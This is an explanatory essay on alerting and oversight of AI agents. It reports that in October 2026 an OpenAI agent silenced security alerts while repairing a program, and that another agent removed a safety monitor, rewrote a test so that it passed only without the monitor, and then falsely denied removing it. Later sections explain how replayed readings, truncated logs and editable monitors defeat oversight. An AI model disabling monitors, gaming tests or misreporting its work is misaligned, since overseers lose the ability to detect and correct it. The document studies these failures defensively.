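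In November, OpenClaw replaced these checks with ordinary scheduled jobs and removed their duplicate filter, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Repeated warnings can now reach users, who may get annoyed and ignore them. A different duplicate filter had caused trouble that spring. GitLab's *GHSA-rxmx-g7hr-8mx4* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to Zalo, a chat app, that could make the software mistake messages from different people for duplicates and drop them. This filter handled incoming messages rather than reports from checks, but the flaw shows how a duplicate filter can treat two separate events as one.

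The default check that OpenClaw sets up for new users also waits until the agent is idle. The agent that copied customer records from 02:10 to 02:50 would therefore not have run the check until it had finished. Even then, the user would have depended on that same agent to report the copying.

A permanent test alert, like the one Prometheus users send through their alert channel, would not work well with Lens. The duplicate filter would drop it for most of each day, and users cannot turn the filters off. Adding the time to the message would get it past the duplicate filter, but the judging model might still classify it as unchanged. Lens keeps a record of every check it runs, including those whose reports it suppressed. If a separate program could read those records and page someone when new ones stopped appearing, the company would have a heartbeat for its scheduled checks and would also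 find out when the budget had run out.

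## AI agents that switched off alerts in October 2026

In October 2026, two AI agents at OpenAI each weakened a warning system on their own initiative, unlike the filters in Lens and OpenClaw, which drop some real warnings because of rules that people wrote in advance. While repairing a testing program, one agent silenced alerts meant for the company's security team. The other left a safety monitor out of a program it was rewriting, then denied having removed it.

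OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October, under a reporting procedure it had announced a month earlier. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a possible case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It disclosed each of these two cases within 12 business days of the incident. OpenAI warns that such reports describe single events and do not show how often models behave this way.

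### Findings that reached nobody

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into test tasks. To avoid leaking information, the researcher told it not to send any messages, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). After the agent had processed 82 Slack messages, the testing program's monitor flagged something but couldn't save the reason, and the program stopped. The researcher told the agent to have the findings saved elsewhere and rerun the program.

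Help Net Security reports that the agent first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. It had passed the repair to a subagent (a second agent working under it), which agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then reversed its conclusion, and the alerts stopped. The monitor kept running and saving its findings, but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true and probably reassuring.

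When the monitor could not save its finding, it failed closed, as a careful designer would want. But this also kept the agent from finishing its task. Like researchers idled by an outage, the agent had a reason to make an exception, and it had enough access to make one itself.

Recording and notifying can therefore fail separately. An engineer who checked this monitor would have found it running, with fresh findings in its database. FirstEnergy's computer staff made much the same check in 2003 and wrongly concluded that they had fixed the alarm system. Unlike that system, OpenAI's monitor was still recording findings, so staff could recover them later. Stored findings help staff reconstruct an incident, but they don't shorten the delay unless someone happens to look at them.

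A company could catch this failure with a separate program that compares the number of findings that call for an alert with the number of alerts delivered. If the monitor saved 12 such findings in an hour and the security team received no alerts, the program would page someone. A permanent test alert, like the one Prometheus users send, would be less reliable because an agent might silence the real alerts and leave the test alert running.

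Without such a comparison, the security team had little reason to be suspicious. In OpenAI's first five months of monitoring, perhaps one run in 20,000 produced a moderate-severity alert. At that rate, a program that made 1,000 runs would raise no alert about 95% of the time, even with the alerts working.

### A program that lost its monitor

On 6 October a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a serving path, the part of a program that passes requests to a model and returns its answers. The agent was to follow some reference code and leave the user's existing tools unchanged. Another agent had already warned it not to disable the monitor, even temporarily. But when Astra handed the job to a subagent, it relaxed this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, which had no monitor. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor,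 then lied*, Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Astra removed monitoring from the user's code because the reference code had none.

The new version had no monitor, and an automatic test that had checked for the monitor now passed only if it was missing. Programmers run such tests to find out when a change has broken something, so the test was also a warning signal. It would now have alerted them if someone had put the monitor back.

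Astra reported that the work was finished but did not mention the monitor. When asked about the monitor, Astra replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls this false. Astra may have used "enabled" to make a narrower claim, but the user was unlikely to understand it that way. Mynavi News reports that Astra had recognised that the new version would lack monitoring and had approved of this, so confusion about the code doesn't explain the answer.

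A heartbeat from the monitor might not have exposed the loss. A receiver can detect a missing heartbeat only if it is already checking for one, and a program that starts without a monitor never sends the first heartbeat that would start the check. ArduPilot's Copter has the same weakness, because its lost-link check stays off if no ground station has ever connected. To detect a monitor that never started, an overseer needs a separate list of every program that should have a monitor.

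OpenAI had already seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. If one monitored agent starts 1,000 unmonitored runs, a coverage figure that counts only agent sessions will still show 100%. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforced monitoring on work its agents start.

### Whose monitors the agents changed

The agents weakened monitoring in the software they were editing, but OpenAI's monitoring of the agents themselves continued. Headlines such as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) give the impression that the agents escaped observation, which Williams disputed, according to Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026). OpenAI's continued monitoring may be why it detected both cases on the day they happened, although the user's question to Astra suggests that a person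 may have noticed the missing monitor first.

Williams said that the monitoring of Codex would be much harder to disable. According to Entre Líneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron*, OpenAI's report explains that in evaluation settings the controls run inside the same service that handles the model's requests, where an agent can reach them. This implies that Codex's monitoring runs outside the agent's reach.

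An alert that an agent can edit depends on that agent's judgement. The Sol agent first judged correctly that safety alerts should continue, and its subagent agreed, but the Sol agent later reversed that decision. The reversal would have made no difference if the agent had been unable to change the alerts. Putting alert controls out of agents' reach is therefore a more dependable protection than teaching agents to reason better about alerts, though a company can do both.

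Monitoring software needs maintenance, even if an agent can't reach it during its own work. If agents do some of that maintenance, one of them could weaken the monitoring that later applies to all the others. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that both models were already available to the public, so OpenAI's customers take a similar risk if they let an agent maintain their alerting software.

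### Too eager to finish, or inclined to avoid monitoring

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why the agents switched off alerts. One possibility is that they pursued their tasks too literally, applied ordinary instructions too widely, and did not understand why monitoring mattered. OpenAI calls this "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The other possibility is that the agents tend to avoid monitoring in particular, and look for reasons to justify what they already favour.

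Several details fit the more innocent explanation. Both agents were doing routine work, and each had an instruction that seemed to support its choice. The Sol agent left the findings in place, though an agent trying to hide something would have had more reason to stop them from being recorded too. Both agents' own conduct was still monitored. Williams said that OpenAI had not yet seen a model remove monitors for openly stated misaligned reasons. But this is weaker evidence for Astra than for older models, because OpenAI believes Astra has more control over what its chain of thought reveals.

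The reversals are harder to explain innocently. The Sol agent had already reached the right answer before it adopted the wrong one. Astra had a clear warning and loosened it without being asked. It was also told to leave the user's tools unchanged, and a very literal agent should have followed that instruction too. Its false denial did not help it copy the code, though a model eager to report success might still make one.

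All the reported mistakes reduced monitoring, which may also seem suspicious, but mistakes that increased it could be just as common. An agent that misread an instruction and sent too many safety alerts would have caused little more than annoyance, and OpenAI would have had no reason to publish the case.

The two explanations do predict different behaviour in tests.

| Change to the task | If the agent is too literal | If the agent tends to avoid monitoring |
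|---|---|---|
| The reference code lacks both a monitor and a harmless feature | It drops both about equally often | It drops the monitor more often |
| The reference code has a monitor and the user's code does not | It adds the monitor | It often finds a reason to leave it out |
| Researchers remove the instruction that the agent cited | It usually keeps the monitor | It often cites something else |
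| The user explains why the monitor matters | It usually keeps the monitor | The explanation makes less difference |

OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, which could make comparisons of this kind. If an agent dropped the monitor in 40 of 100 runs and a harmless logging feature in 10 of another 100, overeagerness alone would not explain such a large difference. But the behaviour may be much rarer in normal work. If the true rates were two in 1,000 for the monitor and one in 1,000 for the harmless feature, researchers would need about 23,500 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

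Resampling, which OpenAI also plans, reduces that problem. Researchers return to a chosen point in a recorded session and let the agent continue from there many times. They could start just before the Sol agent changed its plan and see whether it silences the alerts in most continuations or only in one out of 100. They could then remove the ban on messages from the record and resample. If the agent silenced the alerts just as often, the ban was probably not the real reason.

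OpenAI also plans to examine the models' activations, as its probes do. But if researchers train a probe mostly on models told to evade monitoring, the probe may learn to detect obedience to that instruction and miss a model that evades monitoring without being told to.

The remedy depends on why the agents switched off the alerts. An overeager agent should improve if its instructions clearly exempt safety alerts from any ban on messages. A model that tends to avoid monitoring might still switch them off on other grounds, so its developer would have to change the training or rely on controls the model cannot alter.

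### The severity rating and OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI rated neither case P0, the level at which it pages staff, and neither run stopped automatically. Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. A lower rating is reasonable if it reflects the damage done, but the harm from a silenced alert depends on what happens while the alert is off, which nobody knows when they assign the rating. It would be safer to rate such a case by the most serious event the missing alert could have hidden.

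Paging someone about every change to a monitor would produce needless pages, since engineers often have good reasons to alter monitoring software. On 3 October, for example, the researcher had asked the agent to change where the findings were saved. A narrower rule could page someone only when a change means that fewer people receive alerts or fewer programs are monitored, and nobody responsible for security has approved it.

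OpenAI has strengthened Auto-Review, which has a second model check certain actions before an agent takes them. This reviewer now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal Codex use and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, yet neither October run stopped. The new instructions should make the reviewer less likely to accept an agent's misreading of a request as ordinary work. But the check still relies on a model's judgement, and a reviewer that sees the same ambiguous request may misread it too.

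OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for monitoring every category of work, and to automatically end any work that falls short. Mynavi News reported on 23 October that this was still in development. Control Room, which OpenAI announced less than three weeks later, seems to carry out part of the plan by tying each job to an approved safety case. This requirement would address the unmonitored launches more directly than Auto-Review does, because a job would need approval to run even if no reviewer had noticed a problem.

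An approved safety case shows that someone planned for a monitor, but the monitor can be lost later, as happened when Astra rewrote the program it was migrating. Each time the job runs, OpenAI would need a check that the agent can't edit to confirm that the monitor is present and its alerts arrive. Independent testing of that check would help, since METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found that summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

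## Forged readings at Natanz, and how signals and logs are authenticated

When an OpenAI agent silenced alerts in October 2026, the security team received nothing. A forged signal can be more misleading, because the overseer receives something that looks normal. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers found in 2010. Its makers wrote it to damage centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, and one version showed operators old readings while it interfered with the machines.

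### What the operators saw

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a very fast rotor, which can break if the pressure or speed is wrong. At Natanz, small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors, worked the valves, and sent the readings to the operators' screens. Anyone who took over a controller could therefore also choose what the operators saw.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) distinguishes two versions of Stuxnet. Before raising the gas pressure, the earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, which it then replayed in a loop until the attack ended. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe the same recording in *Stuxnet 0.5* and conclude that it kept technicians and other systems from noticing a change.

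The later version altered the speed of the rotors. Langner complains that most accounts wrongly describe it as replaying readings too. Instead, it suspended the controller's normal program, so a screen showing the speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. A healthy rotor runs at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked normal. Langner's account is consistent with the security company Symantec's earlier *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), which found that the recording routine in the later version was unfinished and never ran. How often operators at Natanz saw false values is unknown, because no one has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

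The alarm software could not help, because it received the same replayed readings as the screens. Both depended on one controller, so the alarms were not an independent check. The plant also had a protection system to isolate failing centrifuges, but the earlier version of Stuxnet attacked that system. Engineers who used an infected computer to inspect a controller's program would not have seen the added code, because Stuxnet hid it. Someone submitted the earlier version to a public scanning service in 2007, and according to Langner the antivirus industry took six years to recognise it as malware.

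Some electricity companies use a rule that flags unchanged readings. That rule would have missed the 21-second loop, because the loop's values kept changing, and it might have raised false alarms all day if applied to rotor speed. A check for exact repetition would have worked better, since readings from real sensors vary slightly and almost never repeat exactly for 21 seconds.

### How to check who sent a heartbeat, and when

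A message authentication code lets a receiver check that a heartbeat came from the right sender. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. Someone without the key can't produce a matching tag for a changed or invented message. Signed drone heartbeats rely on the same principle.

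Both sides hold the key, so the tag cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote the message. A digital signature avoids this problem because the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. Symantec found a Stuxnet component from January 2010 that carried a valid signature from Realtek, a chip maker. The issuer of Realtek's certificate did not revoke it until July.

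An intruder without the key can still replay an old message. A heartbeat recorded on Monday still has a correct tag on Tuesday, just as the loop at Natanz consisted of genuine readings. The usual defence is to number the heartbeats and include the number when calculating the tag. If the last heartbeat accepted was number 5,017, the receiver rejects a copy of number 4,200. Unless the receiver stores the last accepted number through a restart, it will accept every old heartbeat again.

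A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. An intruder who controls the link could hold back heartbeats and deliver them later in the right order. To prevent this, the receiver can send a challenge, a random number it has never used before, which the sender must include in its tagged reply. Nobody could have prepared that reply earlier, so the sender must have been working after the challenge went out. This method needs a two-way link and doubles the traffic.

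None of these checks would have exposed an infected controller at Natanz, because the controller would have held the key. It could have sent a false pressure reading with a valid tag, the next sequence number and the right answer to any challenge. Giving each sensor its own key would have defeated the loop of recorded readings if the sensors also answered fresh challenges. Even then, a badly calibrated sensor would sign a wrong value.

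Authentication establishes where a message came from and its place in the order. It does not establish that the message is true.

### A chain through three log entries

Investigators need to trust stored records as well as live signals. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, an experienced attacker often attacks the logging system first. The basic protection is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches the first.

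In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 3 times the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Suppose an agent's log has three entries, and someone later changes one of them from 400 copied records to 4.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
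|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened 12 files | 36 | 36 |
| 2. Copied 400 records, changed to 4 | 52 | 64 |
| 3. Ran 5 tests | 79 | 63 |

The third entry still has the same text, but its fingerprint has changed from 79 to 63. An overseer who kept only the number 79 would know that something earlier in the log had changed. The toy version has 100 possible fingerprints, so about one careless change in 100 would go unnoticed. Real hash functions have so many that an accidental match is practically impossible.

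An intruder can defeat the chain if the only copy of the last fingerprint is stored with the log. They could change the second entry, recalculate the fingerprints from there on, and replace the last one, 79, with 63. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this only until the intruder takes over the machine and finds the key.

### Destroying each key after use

Changing the key after every entry, and destroying the old one, protects whatever the machine wrote before the intruder arrived. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for logs. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined it with a hash chain, and published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In simplified form, the machine does three calculations for each entry:

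1. fingerprint *j* = hash(fingerprint *j* − 1, entry *j*)
2. tag *j* = authentication code of fingerprint *j*, made with key *j*
3. key *j* + 1 = hash(key *j*)

It then erases key *j*. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can calculate all the others from it.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after the third entry, when it holds only key 4. To change the second entry undetected, the intruder needs a new tag made with key 2. But a hash function can't be run backwards, so key 4 doesn't reveal key 3 or key 2. When the trusted machine recalculates key 2 and checks the tag, it won't match the altered entry.

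The inspector has to check every tag, however, because the intruder can change entry 2, recalculate the fingerprints, and keep adding entries with valid tags from key 4 onward. The old tags on entries 2 and 3 no longer match, but the newest tag does. Ma and Tsudik point out that someone who checks only the newest tag would accept the altered log until a full check exposed it.

The method also depends on erased keys being unrecoverable. An automatic backup or a saved image of the machine's memory could preserve an old key, which an attacker could use to rewrite every entry made since.

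The most important weakness for AI agents is that an intruder can write anything in the log after taking over the machine. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect those later entries. Their scheme suits a machine that keeps accurate logs for months before an outside attacker takes it over. An agent that controls its own machine from the start can make false entries at any time, all with valid tags. The logging software and its keys therefore have to be kept out of the agent's reach.

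### Logs cut short, and copies kept elsewhere

Removing the last entries is easier than changing them. If someone deletes entry 3 from the example, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain with valid tags. An inspector who doesn't know how many entries to expect has no reason to suspect that a third is missing.

To reveal whether a log has been shortened, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing record and destroy the last key when it finishes the log. A log without that record is suspicious. The trusted machine also receives notice when a log begins, so it can detect the deletion of a whole file. But an intruder can shorten a log that is still open, because it has no closing record yet.

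Writing entries at a fixed rate, like a heartbeat, solves this because a reader knows how many to expect. At one entry a minute, a full day's log should contain 1,440 entries, so a log with 1,400 is missing 40 minutes. Ma and Tsudik object that most events happen at irregular times, so a fixed rate wastes computing power and storage.

They prefer to combine all the tags into one. Each time the machine adds an entry, it merges the new tag into a running total and erases the separate tag. Someone who wants to remove entry 3 needs the total from after entry 2, which no longer exists on the machine. The method also saves space. The older scheme stores at least 512 bits of fingerprint and tag with each entry, or 640 megabytes for ten million entries, which is little for a data centre but too much for a medical implant. The drawback is that a failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong.

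A simpler solution is to send each entry immediately to a separately run machine. Schneier and Kelsey say the problem their scheme addresses does not arise if a secure and reliable link is always available. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a network intruder in the 1980s, connected a printer for this purpose because an intruder can't erase a printout remotely.

The longer the interval between copies, the more an intruder can remove. Suppose the agent that copied customer records from 02:10 to 02:50 then took over the log. If the machine had last sent a copy at 02:00, the agent could delete every trace of the copying. It could remove only the last second of entries if the machine sent them every second. Where a constant link is impractical, machines can store one another's latest fingerprints, so that an intruder would have to alter several logs at once.

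The second machine needs its own administrators and passwords, because otherwise an agent that finds the password for one machine can alter both copies. The link between the machines can also fail, and entries waiting on the first machine can be altered until it recovers. With a heartbeat between the two machines, the overseer would at least know that copies had stopped arriving.

### What remote attestation proves

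A log can be intact even if the program that wrote it has been replaced. Remote attestation lets a computer prove to another which software it loaded. Typically, each stage of startup hashes the next program before running it and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip adds each hash to a chain that software cannot rewrite. When an overseer's machine sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs the challenge together with the chain, and the overseer's machine compares the chain with a list of approved versions.

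This check could have caught the OpenAI agent that left the monitor out of a program it was rewriting, if the approved list had contained only versions with the monitor. The list takes work to maintain. A team that changes its software ten times a day needs ten approvals a day, and if it approves every change automatically, the check adds little protection.

Attestation does not prove that approved software behaves well. FirstEnergy's alarm program would have passed in 2003, because the bug was in the maker's own version. AI models pose a harder problem, because a matching hash can confirm that a company is running the same model it tested, but the model may act differently when its instructions change. The agent that silenced alerts in October would have had the same hash before and after its decision changed.

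Ordinary attestation also describes the software only as it was when loaded, so an intruder who alters a running program may leave the recorded hashes unchanged.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for its devices. A device sends a request only to a server that can show it is running software listed in a public log. Apple uses this check to protect customers' data from whoever runs the servers, but the check does not show whether a model's answers or actions are good.

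### Signed logs for AI agents

Many agents keep logs that are much less secure than these methods allow. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that most use a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends that only the software running the agent be able to write to the log.

Checking signatures takes very little time compared with running a model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system for agents that work across several organisations. All the checks on a request that used one tool took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, which adds roughly 0.02% to a one-second model call. This overhead is far smaller than OpenAI's estimate of 20% for monitoring conduct. If 10,000 agents each made one request a second, the checks would keep about two such laptop processors busy. That figure is extrapolated from the time for a single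 request, as the researchers did not test thousands of agents at once.

In the same study, the system detected changed entries and forged signatures but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Ma and Tsudik had described this weakness many years earlier. Regularly sending the number of entries to another machine would largely remove it.

Recording an agent's actions may take much longer than checking signatures. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records of agent runs, cites the study *Absolute, not relative*. That study found that recording added a fixed time per machine, 4.56 or 2.19 seconds depending on the setting, rather than a percentage of the work. A 4.56-second delay would add 46% to a ten-second task but only 0.13% to an hour's work. A company that runs many short tasks should measure the delay on its own machines before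 relying on a percentage measured elsewhere.

Other proposals give targets. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims for less than a millisecond per event. *Mandato* (2026), a design in which agents act under signed permissions, aims to add a delay of at most 5% of a tool's typical running time in 95% of calls that need no human approval. Its test plan also includes restarting its own components and counting any calls that the log misses, with a target of zero.

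Missing entries are the main difficulty. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment from another paper in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the software that ran the agents flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

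The theory predicts the first result, because a chain can't reveal an entry that was never added to it. The second result is encouraging but rests on few cases.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also discusses a company's claim that its agent did nothing outside its permissions. One authentic log entry that records a forbidden action can refute the claim, provided that the list of permissions is complete. Authentic entries alone cannot confirm it, however many there are, because the agent may have done something that nobody recorded. To support the claim, the company needs independent records that would have shown a violation if there had been one.

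### Measurements that the system does not control

Network equipment can provide such a record. Suppose an agent's log shows that it sent 40 megabytes overnight, but the company's router counted two gigabytes going to an outside address. Even if the agent signed its log correctly, the overseer has good reason to investigate. The router has to be out of the agent's control, and the company has to pay for storage. If 10,000 agents make 1,000 connections a day and each record takes 100 bytes, the records fill a gigabyte a day. The records usually show only where the data went and how much was sent, because encryption hides the content.

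The two records will never match exactly, since networks resend lost data and programs count differently. If agents send 100 gigabytes a night and the totals normally differ by up to 5%, the stolen two gigabytes would fit within the usual difference. Comparing the records for each agent or each destination separately would make the theft stand out, but would also produce more false alarms.

A power meter can reveal hidden computing. Suppose a server uses 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 when its chips are busy. Its log shows no work between 02:00 and 04:00, but the meter records 18 kilowatt-hours instead of the expected 4. The extra 14 would be enough to run the chips at full load for an hour and three-quarters. Installing a meter on every server costs money, and someone has to learn what normal use looks like. The meter is better suited to catching an unauthorised training run than to catching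 the agent that copied customer records. It would be nearly useless against that agent, because copying files takes little power.

Physical inspection is slower and needs people, but it can reveal damage that does not show on a control screen. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported on Natanz about every three months. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compared these reports. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 centrifuge groups in one section, and Albright and colleagues estimated that it had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

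According to officials, up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, or about 870 of the November total. Losing 1,000 within a few months was therefore unusual, though routine breakage may have made the trouble harder to recognise at first. Uranium production rose over the same period, so anyone using output as the independent measurement would have thought the plant was doing well.

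The inspections did not establish the cause either. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out badly made parts. Iran had never let inspectors see the control equipment in enough detail to identify it.

Listening to the centrifuges would have been a faster and cheaper check for staff at the plant. A group of 164 centrifuges changing speed together makes a noticeable sound, and Langner thinks experienced workers could have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection.

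## What laws and official guidance require

American grid companies must run a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm software fails. The European Union's AI Act and the new AI laws of California and New York require companies to keep records, make someone responsible for oversight, and report serious incidents to the authorities, but none of these laws expressly requires a comparable warning. The closest official counterpart to the grid rule is a set of ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026.

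An incident report serves a different purpose from a warning signal, and it can be made only after someone has found the incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body.

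### The EU's AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's rules on logs and oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify risks. This rule covers recording, so a company could comply with it even if nobody read the logs.

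Article 14 comes closer to requiring an alert, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively, notice anomalies and stop it. An alert would be an obvious way to do this, but the article doesn't mention one, and a screen that somebody watches might be enough. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, which could require alerts and paging. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data after the sale. This could reveal a pattern of missed alarms, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that was copying files.

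The Act's protection against tampering is aimed mainly at outsiders. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how the systems work. A researcher had asked the agent that silenced OpenAI's alerts on 3 October to repair the program, so it was not an outsider.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

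An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, an ordinary coding agent will probably not count as high-risk. If the agent that copied customer records worked for a European company, the EU's data protection regulation would be more relevant. It gives the company 72 hours to report a personal data breach, again counted from when the company becomes aware of it.

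Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the part of the Act that applies to them. The Code's reporting deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company.

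These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be after it hears of the incident. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A five-day deadline would therefore have ended on 25 July instead of 21 July.

The Code's security measures call for intrusion-detection tools and a security team to monitor their alerts. These measures are meant to protect model weights from theft, so they wouldn't necessarily catch an agent misusing access it already had.

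### California, New York and the US Senate

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
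- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the first three, because nobody was hurt and the damage seems to have been far below the threshold. Astra's false denial in October looks more like the fourth, because it happened during ordinary work and concerned a monitor. But a regulator would still have to show that leaving a monitor out of one program had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

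SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical incidents. A company that promised in its framework to page someone within 15 minutes could be penalised for failing to do so, but the law doesn't require it to make that promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The period starts when the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay reporting until it is certain, but the company has no duty to look for those facts.

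S. 5601, a bill in the US Senate, would also set a 72-hour deadline. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that Congress is considering such a rule for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

NIST wrote the October practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, here means artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told agencies to use the new term. The practices are for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks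 with little human supervision.

The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt, so it is much broader than the state laws' definitions. It seems to cover both the Hugging Face break-in and the agent that silenced OpenAI's alerts.

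The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition of a control incident in one respect. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding a command in a web page that the agent read. If such a command had made the agent copy the customer records, the copying would not be a control incident. The person who receives the alert at 02:14 can't know whether an attacker caused the copying, so the alert and the first response have to be the same in both cases.

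The practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. Operators should first define what each agent may do, then review its actions, reasoning and outputs, partly in real time. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so they can check one another. Using different families addresses the worry that a monitor may share the blind spots of a closely related agent.

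The practices also recommend canaries, traps that reveal when an agent has accessed something it shouldn't. A canary might be a fake password stored on a machine the agent has no reason to access, with an alert that fires if anyone uses the password. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million runs were bad. If 50 of the bad runs triggered a canary and one good run did so by accident, about 98% of the alerts would be true, compared with 0.94% for the monitor that reviewed every run. The canaries would miss the other 50 bad runs, so they can't replace the monitor.

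The practices are weakest on alerts. They include severity scoring, drills and ways to stop an agent quickly, but as the National Law Review summarizes them, they set no limit on how long an alert may take to reach a person. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more specific. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices do call for policies on shutting agents down when a monitor stops working or someone tampers with it. Under such a policy, a monitor's failure could stop the agent even if nobody read the alert, as in a system that fails closed.

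The document is much stronger on tampering than the laws are. It recommends that agents have no access to the monitoring or its logs, and that the logs be time-stamped, hard to alter and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did. Operators should also keep a record of actions that the controls rejected. A log of only successful actions would not show an agent's repeated attempts to do something the controls block. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain text designed to exploit the monitor that reads it.

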